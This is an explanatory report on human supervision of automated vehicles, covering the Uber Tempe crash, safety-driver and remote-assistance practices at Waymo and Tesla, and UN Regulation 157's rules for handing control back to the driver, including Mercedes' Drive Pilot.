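The road curved before the crash site, and the NTSB thought that even an attentive driver might not have noticed Herzberg until the road straightened, 74 metres and 3.9 seconds before impact. It calculated that a driver who braked fully within 1.9 seconds of that point would have stopped in time. This figure is cautious because it subtracts the car's full stopping time from the 3.9 seconds. Subtracting the braking distance from the 74 metres instead gives a limit of about 2.6 seconds. Attentive drivers in the BMW study responded to a drifting car in less than 1.5 seconds.

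Street lamps lit the road. Four nights later, a police officer driving the same car at 5 mph could see a colleague with a bicycle from 194 metres away, though the officer knew what to look for.

An attentive driver might still have waited for the car to act, as some did in the Volvo experiments. Uber instructed its drivers to intervene in an emergency only if a collision was truly imminent, which gave them a further reason to wait. But it also required them to keep their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake, which would have saved some time in intervening.

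Vasquez was not watching the road. Her phone was streaming a television programme throughout the trip, and she spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards where she had put it. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds and came one lap before the crash, on the same stretch of road. In the last three minutes before the crash, she looked down 23 times. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but its records showed no input.

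The driver's final look down lasted about 5 seconds, so a 5-second alert like Ford's would have sounded about when she looked up anyway. A 3-second alert would have left her a little under 2 seconds to look up, respond and still stop. Either alert would also have sounded several times earlier in the trip, when a supervisor could have acted on it.

### How Uber left her alone with the task

When Vasquez began her training in 2017, each test car carried two people. One watched the road from the driver's seat, and the other sat in the passenger seat and recorded unusual events on a laptop. After fitting a tablet that made recording simpler, Uber merged the two jobs that autumn, which let it run more cars. Cruise, a rival owned by General Motors, still used two people, according to Fortune (2019).

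A second person in the car could have noticed Herzberg, and would also have made it awkward for the driver to watch television. If two people each looked away a third of the time, independently, both would be looking away about a ninth of the time. The actual share could be higher, because one may relax when the other is there, and the passenger had notes to take.

Each car had a camera facing the driver, but Uber's supervisors seldom looked at the recordings unless somebody had reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, reviews of the recordings caught 18 drivers breaking the phone rule. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the others. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings before the crash. Uber had given her an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017, based on professionalism, collaboration and initiative.

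Her three-week training course at Uber did cover the hazard, with a closed track where motorised dummies stepped into the road. Drivers also told investigators that they routinely met people crossing the road away from crossings. The course taught drivers how to respond to a pedestrian, but knowing how to respond doesn't ensure that they stay attentive on a 73rd uneventful lap.

Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking whenever its system was driving, because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo later ran 20 simulations, varying how Herzberg walked. Its emergency braking avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed perfect sensors, and the car was going slightly faster than 43 mph, the maximum speed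 at which Volvo's pedestrian braking was meant to work. But when Thatcham Research, a British car-testing centre, drove the same model of car at the same speed towards a dummy with a bicycle, the car either missed it or slowed significantly.

### Cause and punishment

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the system because her phone distracted her. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of drivers and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. It also listed Herzberg's decision to cross there, possibly under the influence of methamphetamine, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

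Vasquez could override the system at any moment by braking or steering, and she would probably have had time to do so if she had been watching. Uber decided how many people would watch, whether anyone checked on them and which other safeguards stayed on. The NTSB called her distraction a typical effect of complacency. That is plausible after 73 laps, but she put the phone in place before the drive began, so she also deliberately broke a rule she knew.

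The criminal case addressed only Vasquez's responsibility. Prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide. On 28 July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to Newsday (2023). The conviction was for an undesignated felony, which a court can later reclassify as a misdemeanour, LAist reports. Endangerment means exposing someone to a serious risk, so her plea established her responsibility for failing to watch, but not how much she contributed to the death. Because there was no trial, no jury weighed her responsibility against Uber's, whereas a jury in the *Benavides* case did weigh the driver's against Tesla's.

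### What test programmes changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash. It resumed that December on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. A car braking from 25 mph needs less than a third of the distance it needs from 45 mph.

| | Before the crash | From December 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| People in the car | 1 | 2 |
| Longest time driving per shift | 10 hours | 4 hours |
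| Compulsory break after | 4.5 hours | 2 hours |
| Check on attention | Occasional review of video | Live camera alert, with a report to a supervisor |
| Volvo's emergency braking | Off | On |
| Delay before emergency braking | 1 second | None |

The shift limits would not have helped in Tempe, where Vasquez had been driving for about 45 minutes and the NTSB found no sign of fatigue. The camera and the second person address what went wrong more directly. Uber also changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changes, and to allow for people crossing the road anywhere. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new version began braking more than 4 seconds before the original impact.

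Pennsylvania published guidance in July 2018 that asked for either a second person or extra driver training for tests above 25 mph. All six developers testing there in 2019 used two people. Arizona had made no such change by the time the NTSB reported, so another company could still have tested as Uber had.

Researchers have also tried to improve the monitoring of safety drivers. *Classification of Safety Driver Attention During Autonomous Vehicle Operation* (2023) describes a system that combines driver and vehicle data into an attention score, which could trigger a warning or an intervention.

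### How often trained drivers succeed

The best evidence that safety drivers can prevent crashes comes from Waymo, Google's sister company. In 2019 its cars drove 6.1 million miles around Phoenix with trained operators at the wheel. Whenever an operator took over, Waymo simulated what the car would have done without the intervention (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020, *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*). In 29 cases the car would have touched another vehicle or person.

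The cars were also involved in 18 real contacts, one of them during a further 65,000 miles with nobody at the wheel. In 14 of the 18, another vehicle ran into the back of the Waymo, which an operator can do little to prevent. Even if operators should have prevented all of the other four, they succeeded in 29 of 33 cases, or 88%. Unlike the Autopilot crash records, these figures include hazards that people avoided, so they allow a rough estimate of controllability. The estimate is close to the 90% that a C2 rating requires, though it depends on Waymo's own simulations and most of the contacts were minor.

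Waymo's operators also took over far more often than they needed to. More than 99.9% of take-overs would have ended without contact anyway, which implies at least 29,000 take-overs, or about one every 210 miles. Many were routine, but they kept the operators in practice. Waymo also ran a fatigue management programme for them, according to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020).

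Safety drivers can also cause a crash by intervening. In one of Uber's earlier crashes, a safety driver swerved away from an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car.

Waymo's operators had to intervene once every 210,000 miles on average. An operator who supervised 100 miles a day, 250 days a year, would wait more than eight years on average for the first necessary intervention. Koopman and Osyk (2019), in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that supervision gets harder as the automation improves, so a company has to show that its drivers will catch failures when they occur at its system's actual rate. The invented figures below illustrate this.

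| Stage of development | Miles per dangerous failure | Share the driver misses | Miles per missed failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Middle | 1,000 | 1 in 20 | 20,000 |
| Late | 1,000,000 | 1 in 2 | 2,000,000 |

In this example, the danger of testing rises fivefold as the system improves from the early to the middle stage, because drivers relax faster than the failures disappear. By the late stage the driver contributes little, but the system rarely needs help. A company that removes its second safety driver because the tests are going well may be doing so at the most dangerous point.

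### Monitors in robotaxis

When Tesla launched its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, it put an employee in the front passenger seat as a "safety monitor". According to Electrek, the monitor had buttons to stop the car or make it pull over. Jalopnik's *Tesla's Austin Robotaxi Rollout Is About Looking Good And Little Else* points out that the monitor had no steering wheel or pedals.

A stop button can be enough at low speed. Futurism reports that in one of the first rides, a robotaxi was turning into a space that a delivery lorry was reversing into, and the monitor prevented a collision by tapping "Stop in Lane" on the touchscreen. But stopping in a fast lane creates a new hazard, and the button cannot move a car out of the way of crossing traffic or free one that is stuck. That August, a robotaxi failed to complete a left turn, and the monitor had to get out in traffic and walk round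 to the driver's seat, according to Electrek (2025), which argued that Tesla had chosen the passenger seat for appearances.

Electrek reported that Tesla moved its Austin monitors from the passenger seat to the driver's seat when the service expanded to motorways on 1 September 2025. In California, monitors already had to sit in the driver's seat because Tesla told the state's regulator that its cars there operate at Level 2. The Californian monitor is therefore a supervising driver, while the Austin monitor in the passenger seat could only interrupt the trip.

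In January 2026, Tesla began offering some rides in Austin with no employee in the car. Hurd (2026) reported in *The Tesla Robotaxis Roaming Austin ‘Without Safety Monitors’ Are Accompanied by Cars* that monitors followed in other cars. A monitor in a following car has a poorer view of the road ahead than one inside the robotaxi, and can stop it only through a remote connection. By August, the Austin fleet appeared to be running without monitors, according to Bonk (2026) in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*. Waymo tested in Austin for six months with safety drivers and another six without them before opening its service to the public.

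It is unclear whether removing the monitors made Tesla's service more dangerous. Motorhead (2026), a newsletter writer critical of the company, finds in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* that robotaxi crashes reported to NHTSA have risen faster than miles driven. But the service was changing in other ways at the same time.

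## Mercedes Drive Pilot and the ten-second transition demand

Safety drivers and Level 2 drivers have to notice problems themselves, but a Level 3 car has to detect that it will need a person and keep driving until that person is ready. Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, which reached the United States in late 2023, was the first Level 3 system there, according to Dnistran's *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead*. Mercedes paused it in January 2026.

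*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers "automated lane keeping systems", has the most detailed rules for handing control back to the driver. These systems may operate only on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The original text limited them to 60 km/h, and an amendment that took effect in January 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h. Like Regulation 171 for Level 2 systems, the regulation does not bind the United States.

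### From the first warning to a standstill

The regulation uses the term "the driver" for the fallback user, even when the car is driving itself. The driver must stay in the seat with the belt fastened. If the driver unbuckles or leaves the seat for more than a second, the car must issue a transition demand, the UN term for a take-over request.

The car must also check that the driver is available. It needs at least two separate signs from the last 30 seconds, such as a blink, a deliberate movement of the head or body, or the use of a control reserved for the driver. Without them, it must warn the driver immediately. If the driver does not react within 15 seconds, it must issue a transition demand.

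The check uses these signs to detect a driver who is asleep or ill. They don't show that the driver is looking at the road. Level 3 allows the driver to watch a film, and someone absorbed in one still blinks and shifts in the seat.

A transition demand consists of a visual signal showing hands on a steering wheel, plus a sound, a vibration or both. The car has to switch off any film or game on its own screens when the demand starts. Within 4 seconds, the demand has to become more insistent and include something the driver can feel. But the car cannot switch off the driver's own tablet, and Zhang and colleagues found that handheld devices delay take-overs much more than fixed screens do.

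If the driver still does nothing, the car begins what the regulation calls a minimum risk manoeuvre and brings itself to a stop. It must wait at least 10 seconds after the demand before starting the manoeuvre, unless there has been a severe failure. The table shows what happens when a driver falls asleep, assuming the car takes the longest time the regulation allows for each check and starts the manoeuvre as soon as it is allowed to.

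| Time since the last signs of availability | What the car does |
|---|---|
| 30 s | Warns the driver |
| 45 s | Issues a transition demand |
| 49 s | Makes the demand more insistent |
| 55 s | Begins to stop |
| 59 s from 60 km/h, 64 s from 130 km/h | Stands still |

At 130 km/h, the car covers just over 2 kilometres in that time. This would be alarming in a Level 2 car, but here the automation is still responsible for all the driving. Manufacturers can also make the checks stricter.

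During the stopping manoeuvre, the car puts on its hazard lights and aims to brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared, half the rate of hard braking. It must stop in the safest place it can reach. A system that operates above 60 km/h must be able to change lanes to get there, for example to the hard shoulder, while a slower one may stop in its lane. Stopping in lane is tolerable in a traffic jam, but on a fast road the stopped car becomes the kind of obstacle that both BlueCruise drivers hit. Even a car that can change lanes may have to stop in its own lane if there is no gap in traffic.

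A driver who responds cannot easily switch the system off by mistake. During a transition demand, the driver can take over by steering, or by braking or accelerating with a hand on the wheel. Holding the wheel is also enough if the car confirms that the driver is attentive, usually by checking that they are looking at the road ahead or the mirrors. If the driver only presses the brake, the car slows and issues a transition demand, but the automation keeps steering.

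Once the system is off, no other function that continuously steers or controls speed may start automatically. Together these rules guard against the accidental switch-offs that NHTSA found among the Tesla crashes.

### What the car has to handle alone

Ten seconds is much longer than the average driver needs to respond, but the car covers a long distance in that time. The table shows how far the car travels if it holds its speed for the full ten seconds and then brakes at 4 metres per second squared.

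| Speed | Distance in 10 s | Distance to stop | Total | Minimum detection range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 167 m | 35 m | 201 m | 46 m |
| 95 km/h | 264 m | 87 m | 351 m | 83 m |
| 130 km/h | 361 m | 163 m | 524 m | 150 m |

The last column is the minimum forward detection range that the regulation requires of the car's sensors. It is less than a third of the total at every speed, so a car that meets only the minimum cannot rely on its sensors to give ten seconds' notice. It must get advance warning from another source, such as a map, or handle the problem without the driver.

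A planned event is one known in advance, such as the car's motorway exit. The regulation requires the demand to come early enough for the car to stop before the event if the driver never responds. At 130 km/h, that means at least 524 metres before the exit if the car keeps its speed until it starts braking. A map makes it easy to time the demand, and manufacturers can give more notice.

Unplanned events include roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings and a load falling from a lorry. The car has to issue the demand as soon as it detects the problem. A car travelling at 130 km/h that detects roadworks only 150 metres ahead will reach them in about 4 seconds unless it slows down. It may reduce speed during the demand, and it may stop if something blocks the way, but otherwise it has to keep driving in the conditions that prompted the demand.

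The car must handle obstacles without the driver's help. It must be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle at any operating speed, which Ford's cruise control was not designed to do above 65 mph. The minimum detection ranges assume braking at 5 metres per second squared. At 130 km/h, stopping at that rate takes 130 metres of the 150-metre range, which leaves the car about half a second to react. At 60 km/h, it has just over a second, still too little time for a driver looking at a screen to help.

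The rule for vehicles that cut in allows even less time. The car has to avoid a collision if the time to contact, at the current closing speed *v*, is more than

*v*/12 + 0.35 seconds,

with *v* in metres per second. Braking at 6 metres per second squared removes the closing speed over a distance of *v*²/12, which the car would otherwise cover in *v*/12 seconds. The remaining 0.35 seconds presumably allow for detection and for the brakes to take effect. If a lorry pulls in while travelling 30 km/h slower, the limit is 1.04 seconds, a gap of only about 9 metres. The rule applies if the lorry keeps its speed and the sensors could see it moving sideways for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand.

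The ten seconds therefore differ from the time budgets in take-over experiments. Gold's participants would have hit a crashed vehicle if they had done nothing, whereas if a driver ignores a transition demand, the car should come to a stop.

Sudden faults are the weak point of the ten-second transition demand. If one sensor fails, the car has to issue a demand immediately and keep driving. But if it loses electrical power, its brakes fail or a tyre suddenly deflates, it may begin stopping at once. The regulation then excuses the car from any other requirements it can no longer meet, and obliges it only to "aim at enabling a safe transition of control". A driver who was watching a film may have to take over with much less than ten seconds' notice. An analyst using ISO 26262 could hardly rate such an event better than C3. Because the driver cannot be counted on, the protection has to come from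 making these failures very rare and fitting backup steering and brakes.

The ten-second rule also does not address the unsteady steering that Merat and colleagues observed after drivers took over. The regulation lets the car withdraw its steering support gradually, which may help drivers keep to the lane but is unlikely to help those who have not yet worked out where the other vehicles are.

### Drive Pilot and BMW's Personal Pilot

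Germany's vehicle authority, the KBA, approved Drive Pilot for speeds up to 60 km/h in December 2021. The American version offered eyes-off driving in motorway traffic jams at up to 40 mph (64 km/h), according to Slashdot's *Mercedes Temporarily Scraps Its Level 3 'Eyes-off' Driving Feature*. BMW followed in 2024 with Personal Pilot L3 for the 7 Series in Germany. It also had a 60 km/h limit but could work in the dark.

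Particle.news' *Mercedes Pauses Drive Pilot Level 3, Drops ‘Eyes‑Off’ From Upcoming S‑Class Refresh* reports that drivers could not switch on Drive Pilot in rain or at night. In Europe, owners could use it legally only in Germany, and in the United States only on limited stretches of motorway in California and Nevada. In June 2025, Mercedes' American arm announced a software update that made the system available in more situations, including some roadworks (MBUSA, 2025).

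In December 2024 the KBA approved a faster version of Drive Pilot, for speeds up to 95 km/h in the right-hand lane behind another vehicle. The vehicle ahead has just driven over the same piece of road, so the lane is probably clear. But it can also hide a stationary object until the last moment, as the lead car did in the Volvo experiments, and the automation then has to brake with no help from the driver.

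These cars could show how ordinary owners respond to transition demands after months of use, which is evidence that take-over research lacks. Regulation 157 requires a recorder that logs each transition demand and its cause, each time the driver switches the system off, and each stopping manoeuvre. The recorded times need to be accurate only to within a second, which is too coarse for comparing two warning sounds but good enough for counting drivers who took longer than ten seconds. A footnote in the regulation equates 2,500 entries with six months of use, or about 14 a day, so even a small fleet would soon produce a large sample.

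However, national law governs who may see these records, and the regulation does not require manufacturers to publish them. Most public knowledge of hand-backs still comes from simulators.

### The withdrawals of 2026

electrive's *Mercedes pauses Level 3 driving assistance* (2026) reported the pause on 12 January. American buyers of the revised S-Class will get a supervised system that Mercedes calls "Level 2++", according to WardsAuto. The company has moved its engineers to a future Level 3 system for speeds of up to 81 mph (130 km/h) and to a driverless Level 4 system, which it is testing in Abu Dhabi.

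BMW has made a similar change. S&P Global Mobility (2026), a market-research company, calls Personal Pilot L3 a "former" product and describes its successor as a supervised hands-off system that works at up to 130 km/h. The new system can change lanes after the driver confirms with a glance, and it costs much less than Personal Pilot L3 did.

Mercedes gave commercial reasons for pausing Drive Pilot. Particle.news reports that a spokesperson, Tobias Mueller, cited high development costs and a narrow benefit to customers. TechSpot's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* also lists changes among suppliers as a reason. These reasons don't show whether Drive Pilot's owners took over safely.

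Having to hand back control safely probably contributed to both the cost and the narrow benefit. A car that must keep driving for ten seconds after it detects a problem, and then stop without help, needs expensive sensors and backups. Drive Pilot used lidar (which measures distance with laser light), cameras and high-precision maps. The manufacturer also has to exclude any conditions in which the car cannot meet this requirement. A supervised system doesn't have to meet it, so it can be cheaper and work in more places.

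Drivers lose warning time in this exchange. With the old system, a driver in a 60 km/h traffic jam could expect at least ten seconds' notice to take over, except in a severe failure. A supervised system may give no notice at 130 km/h, when the car covers 36 metres every second. S&P Global Mobility expects sales of advanced Level 2 systems to rise much faster than sales of Level 3 between 2026 and 2030. If that forecast is right, more people will have to supervise their cars, a task Volvo's test drivers found very difficult.

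### Whether to hand control back at all

Google decided against cars that hand control back to the driver long before Mercedes sold a Level 3 car. In 2013 it told employees to pay attention throughout while using a prototype on motorways, and filmed them. Some napped, put on make-up or used their phones at up to 56 mph. John Krafcik, who later ran the project as chief executive of Waymo, told reporters in 2017 that people found it hard to take over because they had lost track of what was happening around them. Google stopped developing the feature and worked only on cars that could drive without needing a person to take over.

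The employees' napping and phone use are better evidence against Level 2 than against Level 3, because the employees were supposed to be supervising. A Level 3 user may look at a screen, and falling asleep would trigger the availability warning. Krafcik's point about losing track of the traffic applies to both levels. The simulator experiments partly support it, since many drivers drove badly at first, although most resumed control within a few seconds.

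The objection also has an economic form. A Level 3 car already has to avoid obstacles, drive on for ten seconds and stop by itself. Its manufacturer has therefore paid for much of what a driverless car needs, yet the customer still cannot go to sleep. On this view, it makes more sense to make the car fully driverless than to perfect the hand-back.

Even if the car can stop safely, someone still has to complete the trip by getting it moving again, driving it off the motorway and through town, and parking it. In a private car, the owner is already in the seat and can do this without being paid. A robotaxi company has no such person in the car, so it gains much less from a system that depends on handing control back to a person.

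Several carmakers still plan to sell eyes-off driving. General Motors said in October 2025 that it would introduce it on the Cadillac Escalade IQ in 2028, and Ford said in January 2026 that it was also aiming for 2028. Honda leased 100 cars in Japan in 2021 with a Level 3 system for traffic jams. In January 2025, it said it would offer eyes-off driving in its electric 0 Series and gradually extend it beyond jams.

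Raising the system's speed limit to 130 km/h would address the complaint about usefulness, because the system could then cover most of a motorway journey. Many of its transition demands would be for planned exits, which are the easiest to manage. But the braking distance from 130 km/h is nearly five times that from 60 km/h, so the sensors have to detect obstacles much farther away and the stopping manoeuvre has to include a lane change.

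Unplanned demands would also become rarer as the systems improved, which raises Bainbridge's problem again. An owner who gets one urgent demand a year will probably have lost most of the benefit of that practice before the next one.

The evidence favours a well-designed Level 3 system over hands-free supervision at the same speed. The drivers who crashed on the test track had received no take-over request, and nobody crashed in Pipkorn's later experiments, where drivers did receive one. A Level 3 system compares less well with a Level 4 car, but no carmaker can yet offer private buyers a Level 4 car that works on every motorway trip.

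### What the law expects of the fallback user

The ten-second requirement in Regulation 157 applies to the manufacturer, while national law sets the driver's duties and can be stricter.

Germany's Road Traffic Act lets the driver turn away from the traffic and the controls while the system drives, but the driver must remain alert enough to take over "unverzüglich" (without culpable delay) when the system demands it. The same duty applies when obvious circumstances show that the car is outside the conditions it was designed for, much as SAE International expects a fallback user to notice a burst tyre. A driver who finishes typing a message before taking the wheel after nine seconds may still have broken the law, even though the system's limit is ten seconds.

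Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls this person the "user-in-charge". *Automated Driving Roles* explains that, with some exceptions, the Act protects the user from prosecution for how the car drives while an authorised system is driving. A company called the authorised self-driving entity is responsible for the driving instead, and the authorities can impose civil sanctions on it or withdraw its authorisation. This reduces the risk that the user becomes what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

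The Law Commissions, whose 2022 report led to the Act, recommended that the user's legal obligations as a driver resume at the end of the transition period, even if the user has not taken control. The length of that period therefore matters a lot to a driver who is slow to respond. Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation a step change for global AV use*, reports that the full scheme is not yet in force and that the government still has to write much of the secondary legislation.

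Other countries divide the duties similarly. French law relieves the driver of specified responsibility for manoeuvres the system performs, but not of the duty to take over. South Korea requires a prompt response to a take-over request. Since March 2025, Swiss drivers have not had to watch the road continuously while an approved motorway system is on, but they must stay ready to resume driving.

A UN forum voted on 24 June 2026 for two new sets of rules that cover automated driving in general. One is a global technical regulation, which has no direct legal effect until countries write it into their own law. The other is UN Regulation 185, under which countries recognise one another's approvals. The United Nations (2026) circulated Regulation 185 as a draft on 30 July, although many accounts describe it as adopted. It will take effect at the end of January 2027, six months after it was circulated,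 unless more than a fifth of the countries in the agreement object before then.

The new UN rules separate systems that need a fallback user (ADSF-1) from those that do not (ADSF-2), according to *The UN GTR for ADS*, an article by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT. An ADSF-1 system must verify that the user is ready before it transfers control. If nobody is available or the user does not respond, the car must bring itself to a safe state.

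In *Automated Driving Roles*, readiness requires the user to sit correctly, be able to take over the driving task and be in contact with the steering control before the system finishes switching off. Another provision concerns the user's gaze at the area relevant to driving, and delegates were still correcting its wording in May (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026). These checks resemble those in Regulation 157 and have the same limit. They can establish that a person is holding the wheel and facing the road, but Volvo's drivers showed that a person can look straight at an obstacle and still not act.

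The new approach differs more in how a manufacturer proves that its system is safe. Officials who drafted the rules said the rules rely less on fixed tests with pass marks and more on a safety case, the company's safety management and monitoring after sale, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026). A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. The new approach could encourage manufacturers to adapt the notice to the individual driver, as Liang and colleagues propose. It also gives more weight to manufacturers' own studies of drivers, which may include very few of the slowest drivers.

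Under the UN rules, the fallback user must be inside the vehicle. A 2021 Chinese standard lets a person outside the vehicle fill the role, but a 2026 standard for Level 3 and Level 4 cars defines the fallback user as someone in the car. A company that runs empty vehicles under the UN rules can still employ people to assist them remotely, but it cannot name one of those people as the fallback user.

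## Waymo's remote assistance

A robotaxi has no user who is expected to take over driving, so when a Waymo car's software cannot determine how to proceed, it has to resolve the problem alone, wait, or get help from someone who may be thousands of miles away. In SAE International's terms, these helpers are remote assistants rather than remote drivers. They do not watch the car between requests, and Waymo does not rely on them to prevent a collision.

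### One request from start to finish

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a car at roadworks where an unusual pattern of cones makes it unclear which lane is closed. The car sends a request for help. In a letter to US senator Edward Markey, Waymo's head of operations, McNamara (2026), writes that the request goes to a free agent certified for that kind of question. The agent sees live video from the car's exterior cameras and a 3D picture of what the system has detected, and can rewind the video. The agent says which lane the cones close, then returns to a pool to wait for a request from any other car.

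The automation still controls the car while a request is pending, whether the car is moving or stopped. McNamara writes that the system resolves the "vast majority" of its requests before an agent answers, and that it sometimes sends one even when it could confidently proceed.

Some answers influence the car's movements more than others. An agent can mark a lane as closed, ask the car to use a particular lane or, in the most complex cases, propose a path. The system checks the proposal against its own sensors and can reject or delay it. In one of Waymo's examples, the car held back from a proposed path because a cyclist was about to enter that path. If advice does not solve the problem, Waymo sends a roadside crew to drive the car away. If the connection fails, the car should find a place to pull over.

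Many requests are more mundane, such as checking whether the cabin is clean. The Event Response Team, a senior group based entirely in the United States, deals with collisions, the police and towing. It also has a tool that can prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph with the steering at a fixed angle. As of February 2026, Waymo had never used the tool outside training.

Remote assistance is too slow to prevent some crashes, such as one in Santa Monica, California. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo travelling at 17 mph hit a nine-year-old girl who had run into the road between stopped cars near a school, causing minor injuries. A remote agent could not have received a question, understood it and replied in the time available. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account, mentions a remote agent only after the impact,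 when the agent called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb.

### About 70 people for 3,000 cars

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that, as of 17 February 2026, about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, which drove more than 4 million miles a week. About half the agents worked in Arizona and Michigan, and half in two cities in the Philippines. The median one-way latency was about 150 milliseconds for the American centres and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. McNamara gives the average time between a request and its answer only as "a matter of seconds".

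Latency is a small part of the response time. If an agent takes 10 seconds to study the scene and reply, transmission adds about 0.3 seconds for an agent in Michigan and 0.5 for one in the Philippines. The difference hardly matters for a stationary car. A car moving at 25 mph would travel more than 110 metres in those 10 seconds, so the system has to check the answer against the current scene wherever the agent is.

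Human Progress, a website that publishes good news about technology, argues that Waymo's staffing of one remote agent for every 43 cars shows that the system handles the vast majority of situations by itself. It contrasts Waymo with China, where regulators long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles but have since relaxed the rule. Waymo has too few agents to steer the whole fleet, but the ratio does not show how often the cars need help.

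The number of agents alone isn't enough to tell whether a Waymo car needs help every few miles or every few hundred. If each request took 30 seconds, an agent could handle 120 an hour, and 70 agents could handle 8,400, or 2.8 for each car in the fleet. They could handle 1.4 million requests a week, enough for one every 2.8 miles. Waymo's real rate is probably much lower, because agents need time between requests and some of the 70 belong to the Event Response Team.

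Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, was more open. In November 2023 it told CNBC that its cars got remote assistance every four to five miles, and that it had about one assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars. If Waymo's fleet needed help as often as Cruise's did, it would make roughly 900,000 requests a week. At 30 seconds each, those requests would keep 70 agents busy a little under two-thirds of the time. McNamara writes that software improvements have materially reduced requests per mile, but he gives no rate.

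Waymo does not appear to have published a newer count of agents, although its fleet has grown. A later recall covered nearly 4,000 cars, according to The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones*. Reports in October 2026 described a plan to expand the fleet to 20,000 cars. At February's ratio of cars to agents, a fleet of that size would need about 470 agents on duty. If requests per car fell to a fifth of their present rate, about 100 would be enough.

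### A wrong answer in Austin

By January 2026, Waymo already had a problem with school buses. American drivers generally have to stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm, because children may be crossing. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after a Waymo stopped for a bus and then drove around it, close to children getting off. In November, the Austin school district told Waymo it had documented 19 violations and asked the company to keep its cars off the road at pick-up and drop-off times. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email from NHTSA, Topka (2025) asked Waymo whether it would comply. Waymo said it had updated the software in all affected cars by 17 November, and it filed a recall in December.

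Just before 8 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped in Austin to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo coming from the opposite direction was the first vehicle to stop for it. Three other cars drove past the bus. The Waymo then sent a question to remote assistance, "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed the bus, and an agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed, but there was no crash.

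This account comes from the preliminary findings in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). By early December 2026 the board had apparently not published a final report, and it has not explained why the agent answered "No". The agent may have misread the video or been misled by the other cars driving past. The question also combined two questions, so "No" could mean either that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off.

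High latency is a less likely explanation. The bus had been displaying its signals since before the Waymo stopped, so video delayed by a fraction of a second would still have shown them. The error was also made in Michigan, so the distance to the Philippines cannot explain it.

The Austin incident shows a weakness in the assurance that a car can reject bad advice. The car had made the safe choice by stopping, but it proceeded because of the agent's answer. A car can reject a path if its sensors detect a cyclist there, because it has independent evidence of the danger. It has much less basis for rejecting an answer about whether a bus is signalling if it cannot determine that itself.

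Much depends on the agents in such cases. Suppose, as an invented example, that Waymo's cars encounter 10,000 stopped school buses. The software recognises the signals on 9,900 of them and waits. It also stops for the other 100, but sends a question to an agent each time. If agents answer 98 of the questions correctly, their two mistakes will lead two cars to pass a bus illegally. If the cars instead waited whenever the software was uncertain, none would pass illegally, but they would also get stuck behind parked buses and vehicles that looked like them.

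Waymo could require a second agent to agree before releasing a car from a stop near a bus. Two agents who are each wrong 2% of the time would both be wrong only once in 2,500 cases if their mistakes were independent. But they would look at the same video and might be misled by the same passing cars, so the improvement would be smaller.

The human error in Austin does not explain all the school bus incidents. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a formal query covering 2,895 cars into whether the recall had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the violations occurred after Waymo installed the update. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).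 NHTSA has kept the total number of incidents confidential, and it is unclear how many involved an agent's answer.

### When everyone needs help at once

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, though the cars would sometimes ask a remote agent for confirmation before proceeding. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. It also acknowledges that a spike in these requests created a backlog, which delayed answers and added to the congestion.

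City officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. Some cars probably stopped more than once, because the more than 1,500 separate cars that some accounts describe would be half of Waymo's national fleet. Waymo's cars had roughly one of these long stoppages for every four or five dark signals they crossed.

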